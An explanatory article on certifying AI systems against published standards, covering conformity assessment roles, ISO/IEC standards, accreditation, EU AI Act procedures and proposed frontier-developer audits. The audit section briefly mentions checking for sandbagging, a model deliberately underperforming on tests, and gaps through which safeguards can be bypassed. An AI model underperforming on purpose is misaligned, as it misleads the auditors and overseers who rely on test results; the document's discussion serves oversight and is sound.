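# Third-party certification of AI systems against a published standard

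## Who does what when a product is certified

In third-party certification, an outside organisation checks whether a product, a service, a person's skill or the way a company is run meets a published standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. Makers of electrical goods and medical devices have faced such checks for decades, and AI developers now face them too. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires an assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, though for many systems the developer may do it alone. Assessment firms also sell certificates for the way a company manages its AI. Most of the institutions that would certify AI were developed for physical goods, so the roles are easiest to explain with a simple product, such as an electric kettle.

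People in the field call the activity conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, such as a limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get. The result can be negative, so an assessor who shows that the handle gets too hot has still carried out a conformity assessment.

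If a manufacturer tests its kettle in its own laboratory, that is first-party assessment. If a department store sends its engineers to try the kettle before placing an order, that is second-party assessment, because the store has a user's interest in the result. ISO puts consumer groups and regulators in this class too. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who acts for the manufacturer and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. So is a security firm that a developer hires to attack its AI model under the developer's direction, even if the developer calls this external testing.

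The terms for what assessors do are also easy to confuse. Testing means measuring one or more characteristics by a set procedure, as when an engineer boils the kettle dry and records the temperature. Inspection means examining an item and judging it against requirements, which may be detailed or may be general enough to need professional judgement. Auditing means gathering and weighing a wider range of evidence, usually about how an organisation works. An auditor at the kettle factory might check whether staff test the earth connection on every unit, and what they do with units that fail. If the factory does not meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, which the factory must correct.

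Certification follows these steps and is a third party's formal statement, based on the evidence, that the product meets the requirements. A laboratory's test report gives results only for the samples the laboratory received. It does not certify the product, because nobody has yet decided whether the product meets the requirements. Accreditation is a formal finding that the assessor itself is competent and impartial for a stated task.

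### From the standard to the mark on the kettle

First, a standards organisation writes the requirements. For a kettle, an IEC committee sets out what a safe household appliance must do. Standards organisations commonly sell their documents. ISO, for example, charges 155 Swiss francs for *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies performing inspection* (2026). Many of these organisations do no checking themselves.

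A safety standard for kettles leaves open how many kettles the laboratory should test, who picks them, and how often someone should go back to the factory. A scheme settles these questions. It is a set of rules that names the objects to be assessed, the requirements and the method. The scheme owner, the organisation responsible for those rules, can be a public authority, a trade association, a group of assessors or a single assessor. ISO notes that the owner need not operate the scheme itself. The work is continuous. ISO's guidelines for schemes, now under revision in the draft *Conformity assessment* (2025), have headings for licensing the mark and controlling its use, reports to the owner, complaints and appeals, maintenance, and closing a scheme down. A standards body that only publishes a standard has done none of this, so two assessors using it may test different things and reach different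 verdicts.

The assessment body does the testing, inspecting, auditing or certifying, usually for a fee. Where EU law requires an outside assessor, the member state appoints an assessment body, which is then called a notified body. An accreditation body oversees the assessment body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's system, in which private assessment bodies do the checking and a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors them. Elsewhere, an accreditation body may get its authority from contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. The certificate holder, the kettle maker, may use the mark for as long as it keeps to the scheme's rules.

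The maker buys the standard and pays the assessment body for the evaluation and for later visits. It may also owe the scheme owner a fee for the mark, paid directly or through the assessment body. If the assessment body has no laboratory of its own, it pays an outside one. The assessment body also pays the accreditation body. In *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), the British accreditation body UKAS calls the organisations it accredits its customers. A shopper who relies on the mark has a contract with the shop but with no one else in the chain.

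Manufacturers pay the bodies that assess them, and those bodies pay the accreditation bodies that examine them. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the developers they assess. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a stake in the matter. The usual defence is that an assessor that passes faulty products can lose its accreditation, and with it much of its business. The strength of that defence depends on how often accreditation bodies withdraw accreditation.

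ISO distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessment body can be completely independent of the kettle maker, in that the maker cannot give it orders, and still lean towards a pass because it would like the contract again next year.

### The steps of an assessment

ISO's committee on conformity assessment adopted a common sequence of steps in November 2001, and assessors of very different things still work to it.

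In the first step, selection, the assessor decides which requirements apply and what to examine, and takes samples. It matters whether the assessor takes three kettles from the production line or accepts three sent by the maker. The next step, determination, means gathering facts by testing, inspection or audit. In product certification, the two steps together are called evaluation. The EU's railway agency reproduces this definition, from the ISO standard for product certifiers, in its glossary (ERA's *Evaluation*).

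The next step is review, in which someone checks whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant to the requirements. For product certificates, the reviewer must be someone who took no part in the evaluation. Review is followed by a decision on whether the kettle conforms, and then by attestation, which means issuing the statement of conformity. For the kettle, this statement is a certificate, which usually comes with a licence to print the mark.

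Surveillance means repeating some of these steps later to check whether the certificate is still justified. For example, an assessor might buy kettles from a shop, test them, and compare them with the model it approved. ISO allows a scheme to include all of the steps or only some, so a scheme can leave out surveillance, and a certificate may rest on one examination of one sample years ago. That may be tolerable for a kettle, because its design does not change quickly. But a developer can alter an AI system every week, so a scheme for AI would be hard to defend without surveillance.

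### The standards for assessors

Assessors have standards of their own, mostly in the ISO/IEC 17000 series. Which of them applies depends on what the assessor does.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | In the kettle's case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory that measures temperatures and leakage current |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An inspector who examines finished kettles before shipment |
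| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | The auditor who certifies the factory's quality procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The certifier that issues the kettle's certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The body that accredits all of the above |

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, sort these documents into five levels in their technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024). Level 1 holds the rules for accreditation bodies. Level 2 classifies the activities an assessor can seek accreditation for, such as testing or certification, and level 3 holds the general standards for assessors listed in the table. Level 4 adds rules for assessing a particular kind of object, and level 5 holds the requirements for the object itself. The kettle maker has to meet only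 level 5, and the other levels exist so that people with no connection to the maker can trust the result.

At level 3 of the ladder, AI can use an existing standard. CEN and CENELEC identify ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred one for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. At level 4 they list ISO/IEC 42006, which contains extra rules for those who audit AI management systems. Accreditation bodies have begun to work in that area too. The Asia-Pacific accreditation group's figures for September 2025 include AI management systems among the fields its members cover (APAC, 2026). A management-system certificate concerns an organisation's procedures, so a product certificate is still needed to show that a particular AI system meets a requirement.

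Anyone checking an assessor's credentials should look at the edition of the standard as well as its number. ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, in March 2026. It has stricter requirements on impartiality and independence, and inspection bodies have three years to pass an assessment against it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026) also records a new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. The standard for product certifiers still dates from 2012, but the German standards institute, DIN, has issued a draft amendment to it as *Conformity assessment* (2025).

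An accreditation body accredits an assessor only for particular tasks, known as the scope of accreditation. A laboratory accredited only to test household appliances has no accredited competence in testing a language model, and it should not show its accreditation mark on a report about one.

### Recognition across borders

Suppose a laboratory in Vietnam tests the kettle and a shop in Germany wants to sell it. The shop has never heard of the laboratory, and perhaps not of the body that accredited it either. Accreditation bodies deal with this by examining one another. Evaluators from several of them visit a candidate body and assess it against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass sign a mutual recognition arrangement. UKAS tells its customers that, under this arrangement, each signatory's accredited reports and certificates count as technically equivalent to the others'.

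Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran such arrangements worldwide. ILAC dealt with laboratories and inspection, and IAF with certification, validation and verification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over from both. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), its launch release, states that existing accreditations remain recognised and that six regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations. According to ILAC, the new body had approved 103 full members by its assembly in October 2025.

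Documents and marks have changed more slowly than the legal arrangements. In April 2026, Global ACI wrote to regulators asking them to replace references to the old arrangements with a reference to its own. Australia's accreditation body, NATA, distributes the letter as *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Global ACI expects the old ILAC and IAF marks to remain in use until at least January 2029. It had planned to introduce its new mark country by country as each trademark was registered, but members paused the rollout in April because they decided it would confuse people and might put some assessors at a competitive disadvantage. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) reported that the pause was still in place in August and that a committee was due to discuss the matter again in October. An ILAC or IAF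 mark on a certificate in late 2026 is therefore not in itself a reason for a buyer to be suspicious.

Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, did not join Global ACI at first. EU law forbids national accreditation bodies to operate for profit, and Germany's advisory board on accreditation found that the new organisation's statutes did not rule out profit clearly enough (DAkkS, *German Accreditation Advisory Board*). The European accreditation bodies then proposed amendments to the statutes, and in September Global ACI (2026) announced that DAkkS had joined as a full member and signed the arrangement.

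Peer evaluation gives a regulator or a purchaser good grounds to accept a foreign certificate, but it does not oblige them to. According to DAkkS (2026), mutual recognition follows only where a state's law refers to the arrangement, or where a contract in a voluntary scheme does. That is a safer basis for planning than UKAS's summary, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". Someone drafting a tender or a scheme can provide for recognition in one sentence, modelled on Global ACI's letter, which requires certificates to come from a body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. Specifying the standard and scope matters because an accreditor may have signed for testing but not for product certification.

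Even so, several teams of assessors can examine the same laboratory. The IEC runs certification schemes for electrical equipment that include their own assessments of participating laboratories. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with Global ACI (2026) to encourage joint assessment teams and reduce duplication.

### What the certificate is worth

A product certificate is the assessment body's statement that a particular product met specified requirements when it was assessed. This is useful, but it covers less than most shoppers suppose. For example, a kettle's certificate has no bearing on how long the kettle will last if the standard has no requirement for durability. The assessor also examined only samples, so any conclusion about the other hundred thousand kettles depends on the factory's controls and whatever surveillance the scheme includes.

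A certificate for the factory's quality management is evidence that the maker has procedures and follows them, but a maker can do both and still produce a poorly designed kettle. Accreditation has a similar limit. Global ACI (2026) describes its role as showing that assessment bodies are competent and impartial, but a competent, impartial laboratory can still misjudge a particular kettle.

The maker remains legally responsible for a certified product. BSI (2020), the British standards body, warns in its edition of ISO/IEC 17000 that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". If the kettle catches fire, the injured owner can still claim against the company that made it. The certificate may help the company show that it took care, but that is no defence where the law makes producers liable for defective products regardless of fault. Under EU product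 law, a maker that follows a harmonised standard, one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. This presumption helps the maker get the kettle onto the market, but an authority that finds the kettle dangerous can still take it off the market.

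## Choosing what to certify and the standard to certify it against

An AI system and the company that develops it need separate certificates. When a hospital asks a supplier whether its software is certified, the supplier may truthfully answer yes because an auditor has approved its procedures, even if nobody outside the company has run the software, so the hospital needs to know what the assessor examined. The scope of the CEN and CENELEC technical report, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons among the possible objects of an AI assessment. Most of the debate about AI certification concerns an organisation's management system, a particular AI system, or the safety and security practices of a whole company that develops the most capable models.

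### The organisation's management system

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs part of its work. ISO and the IEC published the main standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of the organisation's AI against criteria it sets itself, and choose measures to reduce those risks. They also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation compares its measures with this list and records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. It must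 then monitor the results, audit itself, report the findings to its managers and correct any problems.

An outside auditor checks that the company has the procedures ISO/IEC 42001 requires and that staff follow them. ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra rules for these auditors. At a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the auditor might read the bias-testing procedure and look for test reports from a few past releases. If the procedure requires a test before every release and the reports are there, the company conforms on that point. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit how much less often the software may shortlist women than equally qualified men. A company could therefore choose a lenient limit, test every release against it and keep its certificate.

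A pass is good evidence that the company knows what AI it has, that someone is in charge of it, and that a complaint will probably reach the right person. It doesn't show how the software treats applicants, because the auditor did not have to run it. The certificate may not even cover the department that built the software, so a buyer should read the scope first.

A 42001 certificate also does not show that a system meets the EU AI Act. The Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight, and a company with good procedures can still sell a system that fails them. Nor does the certificate bring a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard. According to the February issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001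 is "not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act". CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes Europe's AI standards, were nevertheless consulting their members on adopting it as a European standard. Adoption would put "EN" in front of its number, which a buyer could easily mistake for legal recognition.

JTC 21 wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the Act. It supports Article 17, which requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to run a quality management system. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act. EN 18286 therefore fits the Act much more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it is still a standard for an organisation's procedures. A provider that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity with Article 17, but needs other evidence that its system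 is accurate.

### A particular AI system

To assess an AI system, someone has to decide which components count as part of it. A customer-service assistant's behavior depends on its language model, but also on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. If the certificate names only the model, the developer can change all the other components without making the certificate inaccurate.

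Sometimes the assessor also has to look at the people who use the system. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give the example of a model that predicts when a machine will break down. The prediction has little direct effect. The danger is that operators misread it, or stop trusting it after too many false alarms. An assessor who measures only the model's accuracy will miss this, so the assessment should also cover the instructions, the display and how staff respond to warnings.

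The assessor also needs to know what the system is for. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, takes its definition of "intended purpose" from the AI Act. The definition covers the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A company that advertises its X-ray software for children therefore cannot restrict the assessment to adults. The draft also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the provider did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes likely.

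A pass shows that one version of the system, in one configuration, met the stated requirements under the conditions of the assessment. A hospital needs this evidence before it installs the software. A pass does not show how the system performs in other uses or on properties that the standard omits. It also gives little indication of how the developer will respond when someone finds a fault, which an audit of the management system would examine.

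### A frontier developer's practices as a whole

A certificate for one system is even less informative when the developer runs dozens and keeps some for internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company if its general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best in the world. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction.

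The case for looking at the whole company is that an auditor can be right about one part of it and wrong about its overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors and describe four kinds. An auditor may examine the well-controlled public product and never see an internal model with wider permissions. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what customers use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is built into an agent that carries out long chains of actions. Finally, the company may protect its public service well but its model files badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft.

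Auditors would study the company's models, systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company has not mentioned. Staff interviews can show whether people follow the written policies.

Such audits could be shallow or deep, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the auditor can have in the conclusions.

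| Level | Typical length | What the auditors get | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a model, with the option of switching safety filters off; a limited set of internal documents | Achievable now; early pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; safety documentation, computing records and interviews across several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets |
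| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, more extensive monitoring, and authority to look into any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, sufficient to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and otherwise rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and check that the model they received is the one the public uses. Auditors at both levels can find mistakes but are unlikely to uncover fraud. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Their forecast date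 for AAL-2 depended on investment not yet made.

An AAL describes how much assurance an audit provides, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The audit also differs from certification, because no single published standard sets a pass mark for a frontier developer. The auditors would compare the company with its own claims and policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company that promises little can easily keep its promises, and two auditors may disagree about what best practice is. For now, auditors would do better to present the result as a report with reasons than as a certificate. Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, which already test or certify technology and could benefit if companies adopt the proposal, because they might carry out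 the audits.

### Making a requirement testable

Whatever the object, the assessor needs requirements that can be checked. For example, a kettle standard might require the handle to stay below a certain temperature after the kettle has boiled for a certain time, filled to its maximum line in a room at 20°C. This requirement specifies the object (the handle), a measure (temperature), a threshold, a test method, and the conditions of use to which the result applies. Two competent laboratories testing the same kettle should then agree on whether it passes.

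The requirement "The system shall be robust" loosely identifies what is being assessed, but it doesn't specify what the system must cope with, how to test it or what result counts as a pass. For software that flags suspected wrist fractures on X-rays for a doctor, one assessor might understand robustness as coping with blurred images, another as resisting a hacker, and a third as working on a different hospital's equipment. Even if all three settled on poor image quality, they could still choose different test images and pass marks.

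The first step is to specify exactly what is being certified, which here is version 3.2 of the software, with the settings it ships with, on the hardware named in the manual. The settings have to be included because the software scores each X-ray and flags those above a cut-off, so if the developer moves the cut-off, the results change even though the model is the same.

The requirement needs to cover both the share of fractures that the software flags and the share of healthy wrists that it leaves unflagged, because software that flags every X-ray would score 100% on the first measure. Robustness is better defined as a minimum performance on both clear and poor images than as a small drop in performance when image quality falls, because software that finds half the fractures on clear images and half on poor ones shows no drop.

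The method has to specify which images to use, how to degrade them and who decides whether a fracture is present. The requirement also needs a rule for uncertainty, which people often forget. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the software flags 368 of 400 fractures, or 92%. One assessor passes it. Another calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which X-rays were in the test. The range is about 89% to 94%, so this assessor fails the software because the true figure could be below 90%. Neither assessor has made an error, so the requirement has to specify which approach to use.

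A usable version, with invented figures, might read as follows:

> Version 3.2 of the software, with its delivered settings and on the hardware named in its manual, shall flag at least 90% of wrist X-rays that show a fracture and leave unflagged at least 80% of those that do not. The assessor shall use the scheme's sealed set of X-rays of adults without plaster casts. The correct answer for each X-ray is the majority vote of three radiologists. The assessor shall run the set unaltered, then with each of the two levels of image noise produced by the scheme's program, and then with every image rotated ten degrees in each direction. The software passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (Wilson formula) reaches the threshold for both measures in every run.

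Two assessors who follow this text should reach the same verdict. If each collected its own X-rays, they would sometimes disagree about borderline software. The scheme owner therefore supplies a common set and keeps it sealed so that developers cannot train on it. The number of X-rays in the set depends on the design of the test.

The new requirement is also much narrower than the old one. It does not cover hackers, children or plaster casts, so the certificate should not use the word "robust" without saying what the assessor tested. A scheme owner that wants to cover hackers needs a second requirement, with its own measure and method.

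Someone with medical knowledge also has to choose the real figures. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that make sense in every field, since a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that the general standard define families of tests and that a shorter document for each field, called a sectoral profile, set the figures. A clinical profile and a railway profile could then share test methods and laboratories.

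Systems that generate text are harder to certify because the same question can produce different answers. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories check whether the measured property, such as the rate of wrong answers, stays stable, rather than expect identical outputs. The laboratory would first measure this property with the software version and the source of randomness fixed, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use and report how much the result changed. The provider could supply a packaged test environment so that another laboratory can repeat the work.

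### Where the European standards stand

For high-risk systems in the EU, the requirements are supposed to come from JTC 21, whose work matters a lot to companies. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

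After CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, the European Commission reviews it against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, puts a reference to it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard becomes harmonised only once that reference is published.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the AI Act's standards to be cited in the Official Journal. The draft failed its first vote after an enquiry that ended in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. ETUC reports that the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputed points. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the citation to 14 October. The Commission announced it five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

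The standards for the AI system itself are less far along. The table combines *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), the July overview from Luxembourg's standards body, with later notices. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Published; cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
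| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; submitted for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and -3 | Transparency; human oversight | Drafts in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | Drafts in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | Draft in July 2026 |

The enquiry dates come from DIN (2026) for risk management, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) for logging and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) for cybersecurity. By July, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was preparing 35 more. Several of the main published ones are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. Another, EN 18274, covers the competence of professional AI ethicists.

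It is unclear where accuracy and robustness fit in this programme. In February, the second part of prEN 18229 was due to cover them. By July, the series had three parts, all on other subjects, and Luxembourg's list of major drafts contained no general standard for either property. The list is selective, so one may exist under another number. But in late 2026, an assessor checking the X-ray software for robustness had no cited European standard to use.

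To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts. They aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited around August 2027. EU legislators also mention the "delayed preparation of standards" in a recital to the Digital Omnibus, the law amending the AI Act (EUR-Lex).

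It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the drafts are improving. JTC 21's current projects are confidential, except for the texts that go out for enquiry, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for its edition of the risk management draft. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

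International standards work may help scheme owners. ISO and the IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. ETUC also reported a ballot on a proposed standard for assessing functional correctness, broadly whether a system gives the right results.

### Whether it is too early

Many people object that AI standards are too vague to certify against, or that the science is too young, and much of the evidence supports them. Bisconti and Galisai, who favour standards, concede that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that nobody can yet explain the workings of many models well enough to prove them safe.

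The draft on risk management supports the complaint about vagueness. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies with similar products could set very different limits and both conform. A certificate against such a standard might reassure a buyer who assumes the standard sets a limit.

The reply is that assessors can already check two kinds of requirement. The first concerns process. If a standard requires the developer to record every change to a released model and name the person who approved it, an auditor can compare that log with the list of releases on the company's servers, without knowing how the model works. The second concerns narrow uses, such as the wrist X-rays, where people agree on what a right answer is and can collect enough examples. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai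 would have the standard require a gradual release, with monitoring for early signs of harm.

This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but Bisconti and Galisai have not run a trial in which independent laboratories tested the same system and compared verdicts, so the claim that their scheme gives consistent results is still a prediction. Process requirements also share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can document a poor decision perfectly and still meet them. However, if everyone waits for mature science, buyers will have to rely on the developer's own account in the meantime, which is worse than relying on a modest certificate that states its limits.

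A standards body that wants to begin now should choose one use, find people who can set thresholds for it, and publish the requirements with the test method. It should not offer a product certificate for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can list the conditions of use for a system that people ask about everything. It could offer one for the same chatbot set up to answer questions about a bank's opening hours and fees, if the certificate names that use and the bank's settings.

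## When the law requires an outside assessor

Most AI certificates are voluntary, but the law will soon require an outside check in a few cases. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some high-risk systems to pass an outside assessment before they go on sale. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to review their safety practices.

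### Finding the right procedure under Article 43

Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote part of the article in July 2026, so guides written before then may be wrong.

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider must then document its reasoning and register the system.

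The provider of a high-risk system can find which procedure applies by answering three questions in order. The questions follow the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

1. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the laws on toys, lifts or medical devices, make the system high-risk? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. This answer takes priority even if the use appears in Annex III as well.
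2. Does the system identify people remotely, sort them by biometric traits or recognise their emotions? The provider may then assess it alone, a procedure called internal control, but only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications in full. (Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.) Otherwise a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII.
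3. Does the use appear elsewhere in Annex III? The provider uses internal control, whether or not any standards exist.

AI in vehicles and aircraft does not go through Article 43 because those products are in Section B of Annex I. The EU will write the AI requirements into the laws that cover those products.

Software that compares faces on a football stadium's cameras with photographs of banned supporters is a form of remote biometric identification. (Whether data protection law allows it is a separate matter.) Its developer can therefore use internal control only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover the Act's technical requirements. The one standard cited so far, EN 18286, concerns quality management, which is not among those requirements. Unless more standards or common specifications are in place before the rules apply, a notified body will have to assess the software.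 If the software is for the police, a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, does this instead.

Software that ranks job applicants falls under the employment category in Annex III. It influences who gets an interview, so the developer can hardly claim that the risk is insignificant. Under internal control, the developer checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. No notified body takes part, so none issues a certificate. An employer who reads "certified under the AI Act" in a brochure should ask who issued the certificate and against which standard.

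Internal control is a weak check on software with so much influence over people's lives. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the developer examines its quality management only once, without the follow-up audits that Annex VII requires. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other uses in Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. There are too few now, which is a practical reason to wait.

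The wrist X-ray software is a medical device. Suppose it belongs to class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes. According to tables compiled by Jacobs and colleagues, the developer can choose either an assessment of its quality system and technical documentation or a check that the products conform. Both involve a notified body, so the software is also high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body checks the software against the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical-device assessment. The paragraphs of Annex VII on issuing a separate AI Act certificate do not apply, so the hospital should ask for the medical-device certificate and confirmation that the assessment covered the AI Act.

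### The Annex VII procedure

The developer of the stadium software first applies to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. The application includes the documentation for the quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each. The developer must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 of the Act and gives its reasons.

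The developer then applies for the stadium software itself, with technical documentation that must show the software meets each requirement. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the notified body must accept.

The notified body examines the documents and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the data the developer used for training, validation and testing, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out its own.

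The notified body may access the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking and submitted a reasoned request. This protects trade secrets, and for many questions it hinders the assessor little. An assessor can measure how often the software confuses two faces, for example, without seeing the parameters. The restriction is a greater handicap when the assessor suspects a fault that ordinary tests would miss, because it must still try every other reasonable method first.

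If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and states any conditions. If it doesn't, the notified body refuses and gives detailed reasons. A developer whose training data fail the requirements must retrain the system before applying again. The developer can appeal, but it can't take a rejected system to another notified body without that body learning of the refusal, because notified bodies must tell each other about every refusal.

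A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in a regulated product. During that time the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

Buyers will be able to see part of the result in an EU database. For an Annex III system, the provider must enter a scanned copy of the certificate, its number and expiry date, and the notified body's name. The provider does not have to enter the notified body's report, so a buyer who wants to know how the assessor reached its conclusions has to ask the provider.

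### Gaps in the European procedure

For products, Article 43 of the AI Act uses the procedures in other laws, most of which predate the Act. The Commission wanted to spare manufacturers a second assessment, and a notified body that knows lifts is well placed to judge how one might fail. But Jacobs and colleagues trace several gaps to this choice.

The most serious gap concerns custom-made medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts them from third-party assessment unless they are implants in class III, the highest risk class. Under the Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, so the Act's technical requirements do not apply to AI in an exempt device either. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs treatment decisions in which an error could kill the patient. They suspect that legislators did not intend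 the gap, and call for an urgent correction.

The Digital Omnibus kept the condition without making that correction, but narrowed it slightly. A product no longer meets the condition if the outside assessment concerns only matters, such as radio interference, that pose no danger to health or safety.

Because of the same condition, the AI Act does not reclassify an ordinary product that never needed an outside check, even though the product may become more dangerous once AI takes over a safety function. The Machinery Regulation does require a third-party assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, but Jacobs and colleagues found few comparable rules in the other product laws.

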